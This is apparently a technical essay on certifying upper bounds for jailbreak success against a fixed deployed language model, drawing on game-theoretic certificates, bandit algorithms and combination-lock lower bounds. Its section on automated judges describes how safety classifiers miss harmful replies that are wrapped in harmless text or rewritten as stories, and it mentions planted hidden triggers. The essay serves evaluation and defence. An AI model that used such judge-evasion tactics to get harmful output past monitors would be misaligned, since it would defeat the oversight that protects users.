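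*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) goes back to the tree. It estimates the probabilities along the branches and pools data from every simulated strategy that passes through them. Its error bounds cover only the payoffs of strategies in the set the analyst has built so far. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) continues this work with a stricter definition of equilibrium, which helps the analyst choose which strategies to add next. A bound on the strategies in the set helps to estimate the game among them, but it doesn't cover an attack that nobody has added. Zhang and Sandholm bound such attacks using the black box's payoff bounds at the cuts.

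Security researchers have begun to use the same tools. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) simulates only part of a table of attacks and defences, between 5 and 70 per cent in one set of runs, and solves the game from that part. It then measures the exploitability of the resulting strategies in the complete table. This is a sound way to evaluate an algorithm on a test problem, but a tester facing a real system has no complete table. *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) studies certification for general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Red-teaming is such a game when the attacker and the developer disagree about how bad each failure is.

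## Applying the certificate to a model that is already fixed

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithms compute strategies for both sides and then certify that pair. An evaluator of a deployed model can't choose the defender's strategy, because the developer has already trained the model and set up its filters. The evaluator wants an upper limit on how often this defender fails, and the method can provide one with some changes.

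### From two players to one

A fixed model draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. The evaluator doesn't know that distribution and can only sample from it. In a game tree, each of the model's replies is therefore a chance node, like the deal of a card, and the attacker is the only player.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this reduction to attack simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks and block each other's way. They held the victim fixed and trained an attacker by trial and error, with access only to the victim's actions. In one contest the trained attacker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues note that their method has no formal guarantees, so 86 per cent is only a lower bound on the best attacker's win rate.

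Suppose the developer in the filter game has deployed the fair coin between the two filters. The table of four numbers then reduces to two, a success probability of 0.25 for the role-play attack and 0.35 for the encoded attack. The attacker can't see which filter is running, but the evaluator needs only these overall probabilities. The larger, 0.35, is the worst-case failure rate already found for the coin.

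In a longer game, the evaluator computes β\*(*y*) for the deployed defender *y* in one pass through the tree, as before. The pass takes the highest value among the available messages where the attacker moves, and the average plus the sampling margin where the model replies. With the probability given by the correctness theorem, no attack that the tree describes succeeds more often than β\*(*y*).

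Fixing the defender simplifies the calculation but can make the certificate larger. For chess-like games with no chance and the same number of moves at every position, Zhang and Sandholm point out that alpha-beta search with ideal move ordering examines only about the square root of the number of possible endings. A proof that an attacker can't win has to cover every move the attacker might make but needs only one good answer to each. With ten moves at every position and six moves in all, it covers 1,000 endings out of a million. An evaluator of a deployed model can't choose the answers and has to follow every reply that the model gives with appreciable probability. If there are ten such replies each time, the certificate has to cover all million endings. The evaluator can leave out rare replies, which adds at most 0.01 to the bound if play reaches the omitted part of the game at most 1 per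 cent of the time.

In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one message, the model replies, and the playthrough ends with a score, so the tree is very small. Each attack is like a slot machine with an unknown payout rate, and the exact-solver algorithm reduces to UCB1. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) sets UCB1's upper bound for each machine at its average payout so far plus √(2 ln *t* / *s*), where *t* is the total number of plays and *s* is the number of plays on that machine. For a pass-or-fail score and a large *t*, the radius *ρ*(*h*) is close to √(ln *t* / *s*), which is smaller than UCB1's added term by a factor of about √2.

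Auer and colleagues prove that, in expectation, UCB1 plays a machine whose average payout is Δ below the best at most about 8 ln *t* / Δ² times in *t* plays. In a test of a million playthroughs, it would use an attack whose success rate is 0.2 below that of the strongest attack at most about 2,800 times in expectation. UCB1 thus concentrates on strong attacks when there are any. If no attack ever succeeds, all the averages stay at zero and UCB1 tries every attack equally often.

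A model that always gives the same reply to the same conversation is another special case. For such a model, the algorithm becomes A\*, a standard method for finding shortest routes that uses an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to search next. The payoff bounds serve as that estimate. If the only available bound on an unexplored branch is 1, every unexplored branch looks equally promising, and A\* can stop early only by finding an attack that works.

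### The number to report

The original certificate includes an equilibrium gap, β\*(*y*) − α\*(*x*). Once the defender is fixed, α\*(*x*) is a lower bound on the success rate of the attack *x* that the evaluator has found, and the gap bounds how much better any other attack could be. If the gap is small, a red-teamer can stop looking for stronger attacks, but the model may still be very unsafe.

An evaluator testing a fixed model should report β\*(*y*), the attacker's optimistic best-response value, which is an upper limit on any attack's success rate. The gap between this limit and the lower bound on the best attack's success rate matters only if the aim is to find the strongest attack, because a safer model can have a wider gap. Suppose the best attack on one model succeeds at least 89 per cent of the time, and no attack on it can exceed 91 per cent. On another model no attack has ever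 worked, and the upper limit is 5 per cent. The second model is safer, but its gap is 5 percentage points and the first model's is 2.

Exploitability can mislead in a similar way, as the filter game showed. If the best available defender fails 20 per cent of the time against the best attack on it, a model with an exploitability of 0.05 has a worst-case failure rate of 25 per cent. Exploitability also depends on which defenders count as available. If only harmful answers count as failures, adding a defender that refuses every request reduces the game's value to zero. The deployed model's exploitability then rises from 0.05 to 0.25, although the model and its worst-case failure rate haven't changed. Outside evaluators rarely know what else the developer could have deployed, and β\*(*y*) doesn't require that knowledge.

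### The cost of testing 1,000 attacks

Suppose an evaluator has a list of 1,000 single-turn attacks, scores each reply pass or fail, and wants a sampling margin of 0.05 for every attack. Each attack leads to one chance node with two outcomes, so |*A*ₕ| = 2, *C*ₜ = 1,000 and *n* = 1. Rearranging the formula for *ρ*(*h*) gives the number of trials per attack:

*t*ₕ = [2 ln 2 + ln(1,000 *t*²)] / (2 × 0.05²).

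The total *t* is 1,000 times *t*ₕ, and both equations hold at about 8,000 trials per attack, or 8 million in all. If none of the 8 million succeeds, the certified worst-case failure rate is 5 per cent. The certificate covers only the attacks on the list.

A direct calculation gives the same 5 per cent bound with far fewer trials. An attack that works at least 5 per cent of the time has a probability of at most 0.95 to the power *m* of failing in all of *m* trials. By the union bound, the probability that at least one such attack on the list of 1,000 fails in all its trials is at most 1,000 times that. This falls below 0.05 at *m* = 194, so for 95 per cent confidence the evaluator needs 194 trials of each attack, or 194,000 in total, with no successes.

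Much of this fortyfold difference comes from the level of confidence. The certificate's formula ties confidence to the number of playthroughs, and after 8 million the probability of error is about three in 100 trillion, far lower than needed here. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95 per cent confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes about 2,000 trials per attack. The rest of the difference arises because no attack succeeded in the trials. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover attacks that work half the time, whose results vary more from sample to sample than those of an attack that almost never works.

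The direct bound is less flexible than the margin *ρ*(*h*), however. It applies to a run of planned length with no successes, and a plan that tolerates one success per attack needs 245 trials of each attack. The margin is valid whatever success rates the evaluator observes, and it allows the evaluator to choose each attack based on earlier results.

That freedom is most useful when the model is bad. Suppose one attack works 40 per cent of the time in testing and the other 999 never work. To certify a worst-case failure rate of 45 per cent, the evaluator needs a margin of 0.05 for the strong attack but can allow 0.45 for the rest. This takes about 6,200 trials of the strong attack and 76 of each of the others, or roughly 82,500 in total. Certifying 5 per cent for a model on which no attack works takes about a hundred times as many trials.

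Some of this asymmetry is unavoidable. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) studies how many samples it takes to decide whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold, and the same mathematics applies to the highest. To show that one attack exceeds the threshold, an ideal tester would sample little else, but to show that none does, the tester has to sample every attack enough to rule it out. If each of the 1,000 attacks works 1 per cent of the time, the paper's formula implies that any method with a 5 per cent chance of error needs at least 107,000 trials on average to show that all are below 5 per cent. If one attack works 40 per cent of the time and the tester already knows which, the formula gives about five trials to show that it exceeds 5 per cent.

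The number of trials needed per attack rises only with the logarithm of the length of the list. For 10¹⁰⁰ attacks, the direct bound would require about 4,500 clean trials of each instead of 194. The bound is still impractical for a list this long because the evaluator has to run every attack on it.

### Replies with many possible outcomes

The calculation so far treats a whole reply as a single pass or fail. A more literal tree would have a chance node for every token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the term |*A*ₕ| ln 2 in the radius is about 69,300, and a margin of 0.05 at one position takes about 13.9 million visits. The second position has a separate node for each possible first token, and each needs its own visits. The margins also add up along the reply, so after 20 positions at 0.05 each, the bound reaches 1.

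When an attack lasts more than one turn, the attacker's next message may depend on the model's last reply, so the evaluator has to decide how much of that reply to keep. Single-turn attacks don't require this, because the attacker sends nothing after the reply. Suppose an attack lasts three turns, the attacker has ten possible messages at each turn, and the evaluator sorts each of the first two replies into three kinds (say, refusal, hedging and partial help) and scores only the last reply. An attacker's plan specifies a first message, a second message for each kind of first reply, and a third for each of the nine possible pairs of kinds. There are 10¹³ plans but only 9,310 chance nodes in the tree, because plans that begin the same way share samples.

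If the three kinds of reply are equally common and the evaluator spreads the tests evenly, reducing the total margin to 0.05 takes about 130 million playthroughs. A direct bound again takes fewer. Each plan's success rate is an average over the final positions it leads to, so it is enough to show that none of the 9,000 final positions has a failure rate above 5 per cent. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 236 trials of each position without a failure, or about 2.1 million trials in all. With either method, a fourth turn multiplies the number of final positions by 30.

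Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that a better learning algorithm can't always avoid this growth. They consider a player who faces a fixed opponent, sees only the opponent's moves, and tries to do as well as the best simple strategy in hindsight. If the opponent's moves can depend on the whole history, there are games with very few states and actions in which the player's regret after *K* playthroughs of *H* steps is at least on the order of the smaller of *K* and 2ᴴ. The average regret then need not shrink until *K* approaches 2ᴴ, which is about a million for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

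A model could fail only after one particular sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices by the attacker, and behave identically after every other sequence. Because a chat model's replies depend on the whole conversation, the theorem's hard cases can't be ruled out in principle. Real models may not be like this, and successful jailbreaks often have many similar versions that also work, but an evaluator who wants to rely on that needs evidence for it.

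### The other modelling conditions

Zhang and Sandholm assume a finite tree in which the black box lists the available moves at every node. Chat models accept text of limited length, so the list of possible messages is finite but far too long to use, and evaluators have to write a shorter one. An entry may be a procedure instead of a fixed text, such as "have a language model rewrite the request as a poem". The chance node then includes the choice of poem, so the bound applies to the average result over the poems that the procedure produces. It does not cover an attacker who picks out the best poem.

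They also assume perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what it has seen or done. A single attacker who keeps notes satisfies this assumption, but several attackers who can't share what they learn do not. Treating them as one attacker with a perfect memory can only raise the upper bound, so the certificate remains valid. Sorting replies into three kinds is riskier, because real attackers read the full reply and may pick up a detail that the sorting discards. The bound therefore covers only attackers who respond solely to the kind of reply.

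The chance nodes similarly require the defender's replies to depend only on the current playthrough. This condition fails if the model remembers earlier conversations with the same user. The evaluator must either reset the memory before each playthrough or treat the series of conversations as one playthrough. Changes the developer makes to the model after testing are a separate problem.

Pass-or-fail scoring supplies the payoff bounds, because every payoff lies between 0 and 1. A graded score also works if it has a fixed maximum, although the margin grows in proportion to the range. If the score has no upper limit, as with money lost, sampling can't give a bound because, as Zhang and Sandholm observe, a branch with an infinite expected payoff may be so rare that no sample reaches it.

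The game no longer needs to be zero-sum. A fixed defender makes no choices, so its payoff doesn't affect the calculation, and the bound covers every attacker whose plans are in the tree, whatever that attacker wants.

### A judge that misses failures

Everything above assumes that the evaluator can tell a failure from a success. With hundreds of thousands of replies to score, the evaluator usually uses an automated judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

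If the true failure rate is θ, the judge recognises a share *q*₁ of real failures (its sensitivity), and it correctly passes a share *q*₀ of harmless replies (its specificity), then the expected rate of failures it reports is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀),

as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out. The second term comes from false alarms and can't be negative, so θ is at most *p*/*q*₁. False alarms can make an upper bound needlessly high but never too low. Misses make it too low, and a judge that misses a share *m* of failures turns a bound of *B* into one of *B*/(1 − *m*).

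Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues provide data for this correction in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). They ran an automated attack on two Llama models, had one person label all 1,040 replies, and scored the same replies with eight judges. The person counted 48 as successful attacks. The last column of the table applies the correction to a certified bound of 5 per cent.

| Judge | Missed, of 48 failures | False alarms, of 992 other replies | Corrected bound |
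|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 5.3% |
| Matching refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 5.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 18.5% |

If the miss rate were known and the same for every attack, an evaluator could make up for it with more tests. To certify a true rate of 5 per cent with the HarmBench classifier, the evaluator would need 348 clean trials per attack instead of 194.

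The miss rate is itself an estimate, though, based on only 48 failures. Llama Guard missed three of them, so at 95 per cent confidence its true miss rate could be as high as 15 per cent, which would raise its corrected bound from 5.3 to 5.9 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that account for both this uncertainty and the usual sampling error. Such intervals can be very wide. In an experiment on comparisons between two chat models, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that intervals from the standard correction had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1.

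People also disagree about what a failure is. Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth. They had a language model rate harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6 per cent when they counted every score of 3 or more, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only 5s. A certificate therefore has to include its threshold as well as its bound.

The miss rate also varies from one attack to another, which is a more serious problem. A worst-case bound has to hold for every attack, so the correction must use the highest miss rate for any attack on the list. An average can be far too low. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3 but only 5 of the 22 on Llama-2. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news. Llama-3's miss rate gives a corrected bound of 13 per cent.

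Changing the style of a reply can have a similar effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies as stories and kept the human labels the same. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12 to 36 per cent. When they placed harmless text before and after harmful replies, WildGuard, previously the most accurate of their four judges with a miss rate of 2 per cent, missed every harmful reply. With such a judge, an attack that works every time is recorded as never working, and the formula gives no bound because 1 − *m* is zero. Eiras and colleagues edited the replies directly and did not show that a prompt could make a model produce them, but asking a model to surround its answer with harmless text is an obvious attack to try.

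*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy often falls close to chance when the attack, the model or the topic changes. It focuses mainly on false alarms, which inflate claimed attack success rates. People labelled only replies that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, because labelling the rest would have cost too much. The data therefore omit the failures that the initial judge missed, which are the ones that matter for an upper bound.

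An evaluator could have people check some of the replies that the judge passed. A random sample from the whole list would bound the average miss rate, but a single attack out of 1,000 that always fools the judge would hardly change that average. To bound the miss rate for each attack separately, people would have to read a full clean run for every attack, or 194,000 replies for the list of 1,000.

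## Whether untried attacks can be bounded at all

The evaluator with a list of 1,000 attacks ran each one many times, but nobody can do that for every message a chat model accepts. Game certificates might make it unnecessary, because some that Zhang and Sandholm computed contain less than 1 per cent of the game. Whether an evaluator can leave as much untested depends on which parts of a game a certificate leaves out.

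### Where certificates save work

The 2020 paper gives a simple way to build a certificate from two strategies at or near equilibrium. The method keeps every position that play can reach while at least one player follows their strategy, whatever the other does, and cuts everything else. The remaining tree and the two strategies form a certificate, and its gap is no larger than the gap of the two strategies in the full game. This works because a best response changes only one player's strategy, so play never reaches a cut and the payoff bounds there don't affect the result.

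The certificate thus omits positions that arise only when both players depart from their strategies. In Leduc poker, for example, a run of raises continues only if both players keep raising. If one player's strategy is to stop raising at some point, the certificate doesn't have to include longer runs. An infinite game can therefore have a finite certificate.

The saving is easy to count when the game is a payoff table. Suppose the attacker has *a*₁ attacks and uses only those in a set *S*₁, while the developer has *a*₂ defences and uses only those in a set *S*₂. The certificate then needs about

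*a*₁|*S*₂| + *a*₂|*S*₁|

entries of the table, where |*S*| is the number of strategies in a set. The term *a*₁|*S*₂| counts every attack against the defences in use, and *a*₂|*S*₁| counts every defence against the attacks in use. With 1,000 attacks, 1,000 defences and ten of each in use, this comes to 20,000 entries out of a million, or 19,900 if the overlap counts once.

Zhang and Sandholm cite a theorem that large tables always have an equilibrium, to within ε, in which each player mixes only on the order of log(*a*)/ε² strategies, where *a* is the number of strategies the opponent has. For a million attacks, a million defences and ε = 0.1, ignoring the constant factor, each player mixes about 1,400 strategies and the certificate covers about 0.3 per cent of the table.

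The certificate can omit most combinations of an unused attack with an unused defence, but it has to include every attack against each defence in use, because the attacker could switch to any of those attacks. This could save a developer choosing among 1,000 filter settings a great deal of testing. It saves no testing for an outside evaluator of the finished system, because the defender is fixed, so the table has a single column of *a*₁ entries and the certificate needs all of them.

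The square-root saving of alpha-beta search is of the same kind. In the earlier game of six moves with ten choices each, the proof that the attacker can't win covers 1,000 endings, one for each of the 10³ sequences of three moves the attacker can make. The proof includes every option the attacker has, and the search skips only the replies that the defender doesn't choose. Proving that the defender could do no better also requires 1,000 endings, one of which is already in the first proof.

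| Game | Outcomes in the game | Outcomes in the certificate | Attacker's options covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks and 1,000 defences, ten of each in use | 1,000,000 | 19,900 | All 1,000 |
| Six alternating moves, ten choices each | 1,000,000 | 1,999 | All 1,000 |
| 1,000 attacks, one fixed defence | 1,000 | 1,000 | All 1,000 |

### The limit on an untried attack

An evaluator can skip testing an attack only if they already have a low enough upper bound on its success rate. With a fixed defender and single-message attacks, the certified failure rate is the highest upper bound across all attacks. For a tested attack, the bound is its measured success rate plus the sampling margin. For an untested attack, it is the bound set before testing, which for a language model is 1 unless someone can justify a lower one.

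Suppose an evaluator tests 999 of 1,000 attacks, shows that each succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time, and knows nothing about the last one. The certified failure rate is 100 per cent, and further testing of the 999 will not lower it.

Someone who knows how the whole system works may be able to set tighter limits on untried attacks. If ordinary software outside the model closes every conversation after three messages, an attack that needs a fourth can't succeed, so the evaluator can set the limit on its success rate to 0 without trying it. If the software also rejects 95 per cent of all messages at random, every single-message attack succeeds at most 5 per cent of the time. Both limits are correct, but they come from the software and would hold for any model behind it.

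### A lower bound for every black-box method

A short argument shows that no method can use a model's replies alone to rule out untried attacks for every possible model.

Suppose there are *N* attacks. On a safe model, none of them works. There are also *N* unsafe models. On each of these, a different one of the attacks works every time, and the model responds to all the others exactly as the safe model does. Call the attack that works the needle. A certifier is any procedure that runs attacks, reads the replies, and then passes or fails the model. It may make random choices, and it may pick each attack in the light of earlier replies. Two requirements apply:

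- It passes the safe model with probability at least 1 − γ.
- It passes an unsafe model with probability at most δ, when a random draw decides which attack is the needle.

Any such certifier has to run, on average, at least (1 − γ − δ)*N* different attacks on the safe model. The proof has four steps.

1. Fix all the coin flips that the certifier and the model will use. Against the safe model, the certifier then runs a definite set of attacks *Q* and reaches a definite verdict.
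2. Keep the same coin flips, but swap in an unsafe model whose needle is outside *Q*. Every reply is the same as before, so the certifier makes the same choices and reaches the same verdict.
3. The random draw puts the needle inside *Q* with probability |*Q*|/*N*. Averaged over the coin flips, this is *q*/*N*, where *q* is the average number of different attacks that the certifier runs on the safe model.
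4. The certifier passes the unsafe model whenever it would pass the safe one and the needle is outside *Q*. The probability of this is at least 1 − γ − *q*/*N*. It can't exceed δ, so *q* is at least (1 − γ − δ)*N*.

With γ and δ both at 5 per cent, the certifier has to run 90 per cent of the attacks. Even a certifier that fails the safe model half the time has to run 45 per cent of them. The bound cannot be improved, because a tester can achieve it by running a random 95 per cent of the attacks and passing any model on which none works. This tester never fails the safe model and misses the needle 5 per cent of the time.

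Adaptive testing doesn't help, because until the certifier hits the needle, every reply is one the safe model would also have given. The replies therefore rule out the attacks already tried but give no other information about where the needle is. Seeing the probability of every token wouldn't help either, because those probabilities would also match the safe model's.

Adaptive testing can save some trials when attacks succeed only some of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues propose Murphy Sampling, in which the tester always assumes that some attack crosses the threshold and tries one that is likely to do so. They prove that, as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, no other rule needs fewer trials than Murphy Sampling. On a safe model, however, the tester still has to try every attack.

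Computer scientists know the needle problem as the OR function, which equals 1 if any of *N* bits is 1. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* gives it as an example where one bit can prove that the answer is 1, but proving that it is 0 takes all *N*. According to *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, randomised algorithms still need on the order of *N* queries, while a quantum algorithm needs only about √*N*. To use the quantum algorithm, an evaluator would have to run the language model itself on a quantum computer.

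### Conversations as combination locks

Suppose that an attacker chooses among 50 messages at each of six turns, and that only one sequence of six messages works. The model refuses everything else in the same way, so the attacker has nothing to adapt to, and each attack is one of 50⁶ fixed sequences, or about 15.6 billion. With γ and δ at 5 per cent, a certifier needs about 14 billion conversations. At a thousand conversations a second, this takes more than five months. With a seventh turn, it takes 22 years.

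Some chat interfaces let a user resend an earlier conversation with a new message at the end, so a tester doesn't have to replay the first five turns each time. For the full set of sequences, this reduces the number of model replies from 94 billion to 16 billion. The tester would still have to try all 15.6 billion final messages, because any of them might be the one that works.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call this kind of problem a combination lock. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the learner's actions to "rotating dials". The learner gets no sign of whether the dials are right until the last step.

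Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove a lower bound on the number of playthroughs needed to learn the correct sequence for a lock with *K* actions at each of *H* steps. Each step has one correct action, a single mistake can't be undone, and the learner sees the same thing whether or not it has made one. At the end, it receives a reward with probability 1/2 + ε if every action was correct and 1/2 otherwise. This is the same problem as finding the best of *K*ᴴ slot machines when one pays slightly more than the rest, and it takes on the order of *K*ᴴ/ε² playthroughs. With 50 actions, six steps and ε = 0.05, the constants in the proof imply that after 86 billion playthroughs any learner still has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a wrong sequence.

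The varied wording of real models' replies doesn't by itself make the search easier. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) constructs a lock in which the learner sees one of two signals at each step. The last signal shows whether the lock opened, and every sequence of earlier signals is equally likely whatever the learner does. The number of playthroughs needed is still of the order of *A* to the power *H* − 1, where *A* is the number of actions and *H* is the number of signals, including the last. Six messages and a final reply correspond to *H* = 7, which gives 50⁶ again. A chat model that words each refusal differently is just as hard to search if the wording is unrelated to how close the attacker is to succeeding.

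These theorems are about finding the right sequence, whereas a certifier has to show that no such sequence exists. An outside attacker with the same access would face the same enormous search, but a worst-case claim also covers an attacker who already knows the sequence.

### Games without small certificates

Zhang and Sandholm prove two results about the limits of certificates. The matching-pennies result in the 2020 paper is about the certificate's size. In each of *T* rounds, both players choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. After each round, the second player learns the first player's choice, but the first player learns nothing about the second's. Each round is worth 1/*T* points, and the game has *N* = 2²ᵀ endings.

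Because the second player sees the whole record, the first player has to stay almost completely unpredictable. The paper proves that near equilibrium the first player's strategy must contain at least *T*(1 − 2ε) bits of randomness, out of a possible *T*. Such a strategy uses nearly all of the first player's options, so a certificate can leave out little of the game. Any ε-certificate therefore has at least on the order of *N*^(1 − O(ε)) nodes. For small ε, the proof gives a lower bound of (1/4)*N*^(1 − 16ε). With 25 rounds and ε = 0.01, the game has about 1.1 quadrillion endings and the certificate needs at least 1.1 trillion of them, compared with 34 million for a certificate of √*N* endings.

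The same paper shows that approximate certificates can be small if the players learn little during the game. Their size is then at most on the order of √*N* (*D*²/ε²) log *N*, where *D* is roughly the largest number of ways the game can end for a player who has settled on a plan. In a conversation, the attacker reads every reply and can respond to it, so *D* grows quickly and the bound soon exceeds the size of the whole game.

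The other result shows that a small certificate can exist and still be hard to find. The game has a secret string of *n* bits, and the first player names a string one bit at a time. If it matches the secret, the first player wins. If not, the second player decides who wins. The smallest certificate is little more than the path to the secret string, so its size is proportional to *n*. Yet no algorithm with black-box access, randomised or not, can be sure of finding it without examining on the order of 2ⁿ other positions. For *n* = 30, that means searching about a billion positions to find a certificate a few dozen positions long.

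If the first player is the attacker, this short certificate is a working jailbreak, which is easy to check but hard to find. The safe version of the game has no secret string, and the defender can win whatever string the attacker names. A proof of this has to cover all 2ⁿ strings, because the attacker could deviate to any of them, so the safe version has no short certificate.

### Whether real models have needles

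Theorists designed all of these games to be hard, and an obvious reply is that nobody designs language models that way. Jailbreaks tend to come in families, and models often hedge or help a little before they fail completely, which hints at what to try next. Zhang and Sandholm explain the exponential bound by noting that a black-box algorithm is not guaranteed any reasonable guide to where to explore, but experienced red-teamers do have one. The card-game experiments also support the reply, since their certificates were far smaller than the worst case allows.

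This is a reasonable view of most models, but a certificate has to exclude needles altogether, which requires an explicit assumption. For single messages, the evaluator could assume that any attack that works has many similar ones that also work. For conversations, the evaluator needs to assume something about the replies along the way.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, give a precise version of this second kind of assumption. They consider systems with a hidden state, which in the lock is whether the attacker has made a mistake yet. A system is weakly revealing if, for some fixed α greater than zero, any difference in the probabilities of the hidden states produces a difference at least α times as large in the probabilities of what the learner sees. Under this condition, the number of playthroughs needed to find a near-optimal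 strategy grows only polynomially with the number of steps, states and actions. The learning algorithm keeps every model of the system that fits the data about as well as the best one, and acts on the one with the highest achievable reward.

The 50-message lock would be far easier to open if each reply showed whether the last message was correct. A tester could then find the right message at each turn in at most 50 tries, and the whole sequence in at most 300.

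A faint hint would also be enough. Suppose the model hedges in 20 per cent of its replies when the attacker is on the right track and in 10 per cent otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the tester can tell these rates apart with about 1,740 conversations per message, with 95 per cent confidence across all 300 messages. The total is at most about 522,000 conversations instead of billions. If none of the 50 opening messages raises the rate of hedging, the tester can stop after 87,000 conversations and conclude that no sequence works.

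That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that if an attack sequence works on a model, the model will hedge before the sequence is complete. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) studies locks whose observations partly reveal the hidden state, and shows that the number of samples needed to learn must still rise as the observations reveal less. The polynomial guarantee also requires a manageable number of hidden states. If a language model's behaviour depends on every detail of the conversation so far, the number of states may grow exponentially with the number of turns.

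Black-box testing can't confirm the assumption either. A model with a lock that gives no hints produces the same transcripts as a safe model until someone enters the full combination, so the needle argument applies to the assumption too. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has such a lock, then runs a million of the 15.6 billion conversations without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls only to 0.99994 per cent. Nearly all of the evaluator's confidence was there before the tests, so any justification for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how training shapes models or an examination of the weights.

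Past jailbreaks give some evidence of how isolated failures are, but they are the failures people managed to find, which are more likely to have had many variants or hints that led to them. Developers also train their models against the attacks that testers report. This removes the failures that are easiest to find, so the remaining ones may be more isolated than past jailbreaks suggest. Someone who tampers with training to plant a hidden trigger may also create an isolated failure on purpose.

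## What a regret bound certifies over a fixed list of attacks

If an evaluator limits a claim to a fixed list of attacks that is short enough to run, the problem of untried attacks disappears. Regret then gives a certificate that needs no game tree. It rests on an identity from the equilibrium proof, *W* = *F* + *r*ₐ. Here *F* is the tester's average success rate, *r*ₐ is the tester's average regret, and *W* is the success rate that the best single attack on the list would have had in the same rounds. The tester can count *F*. If a theorem guarantees that the tester's algorithm has an average regret of at most *R*, then

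*W* ≤ *F* + *R*.

If an algorithm with a proved *R* of 0.05 succeeds in 2 per cent of rounds, no attack on the list would have succeeded in more than 7 per cent of them.

The number *R* has to come from a theorem about the algorithm that chose the attacks. Suppose one attack on a list of 70 works 40 per cent of the time, the others never work, and the tester picks attacks at random. The tester succeeds in about 0.6 per cent of rounds and has an average regret of 0.39. If the tester used an *R* of 0.26 proved for a different algorithm, the resulting bound would be 26 per cent, which is below the true worst case of 40 per cent. No theorem bounds the regret of a human red-teamer, or of an attacker model trained without a regret guarantee. If they rarely succeed, the model may be safe or they may be bad at attacking it, and without a bound on their regret, their success rate can't be turned into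 a certificate.

The theorem must also include explicit constants. Papers often state only that regret is "of the order of" some formula, which shows how regret shrinks but gives the tester no number to add.

### Seeing every result, or only one

In each round, the tester has a harmful request and chooses one of *K* attacks, each of which is a fixed rule for rewriting a request. With full information, the tester learns how all *K* attacks would have done on that request. With bandit feedback, the tester learns only how the chosen attack did. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.)

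The standard algorithm for full information is Hedge. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof of its regret bound, which is restated below in terms of successful attacks.

1. Give each attack the weight exp(η*G*), where *G* is its number of successes so far and η is a setting called the learning rate. Choose attacks with probabilities proportional to their weights.
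2. After *T* rounds, the average weight is at least exp(η*G*\*)/*K*, where *G*\* is the best attack's total, because that attack alone contributes this much.
3. In each round, the logarithm of the average weight rises by at most η times the tester's expected success in that round, plus η²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's work on bounded random quantities.
4. Adding up the rounds and combining the two limits shows that the best attack's total exceeds the tester's by at most ln *K*/η + η*T*/8.

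The tester learns slowly when η is small and overreacts to recent results when η is large. Setting η = √(8 ln *K*/*T*) makes the two terms equal and gives an average regret of at most √(ln *K*/(2*T*)).

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), bandit algorithms choose among 70 attacks over 9,036 training requests. With these realistic sizes, Hedge's bound is 0.015, but to get it the tester must run every attack on every request, which takes 632,520 calls to the model.

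A tester who has made all those calls already knows how often each attack succeeded and can compute *W* exactly, so with full information the regret certificate is correct but redundant.

Bandit feedback takes only one call per request. The usual algorithm is EXP3, which runs Hedge on estimates. If EXP3 chooses an attack with probability *p* and it fails, the algorithm records 1/*p* failures for that attack and none for the others. An attack that had a 1 per cent chance of selection therefore gets 100 failures at once. These estimates are right on average but very noisy, and the noise raises the second term of the bound from η*T*/8 to η*KT*/2. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove that the average regret is then at most

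√(2*K* ln *K*/*T*),

which is 0.26 for 70 attacks and 9,036 requests. If the tester doesn't fix the number of rounds in advance, the bound is 0.36.

*K* now appears outside the logarithm. This is unavoidable, because Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also show that for any algorithm with bandit feedback, some attack success rates give it an average regret of at least √(*K*/*T*)/20. A better algorithm could improve the constant and remove the logarithm, but the number of rounds would still have to grow in proportion to the number of attacks.

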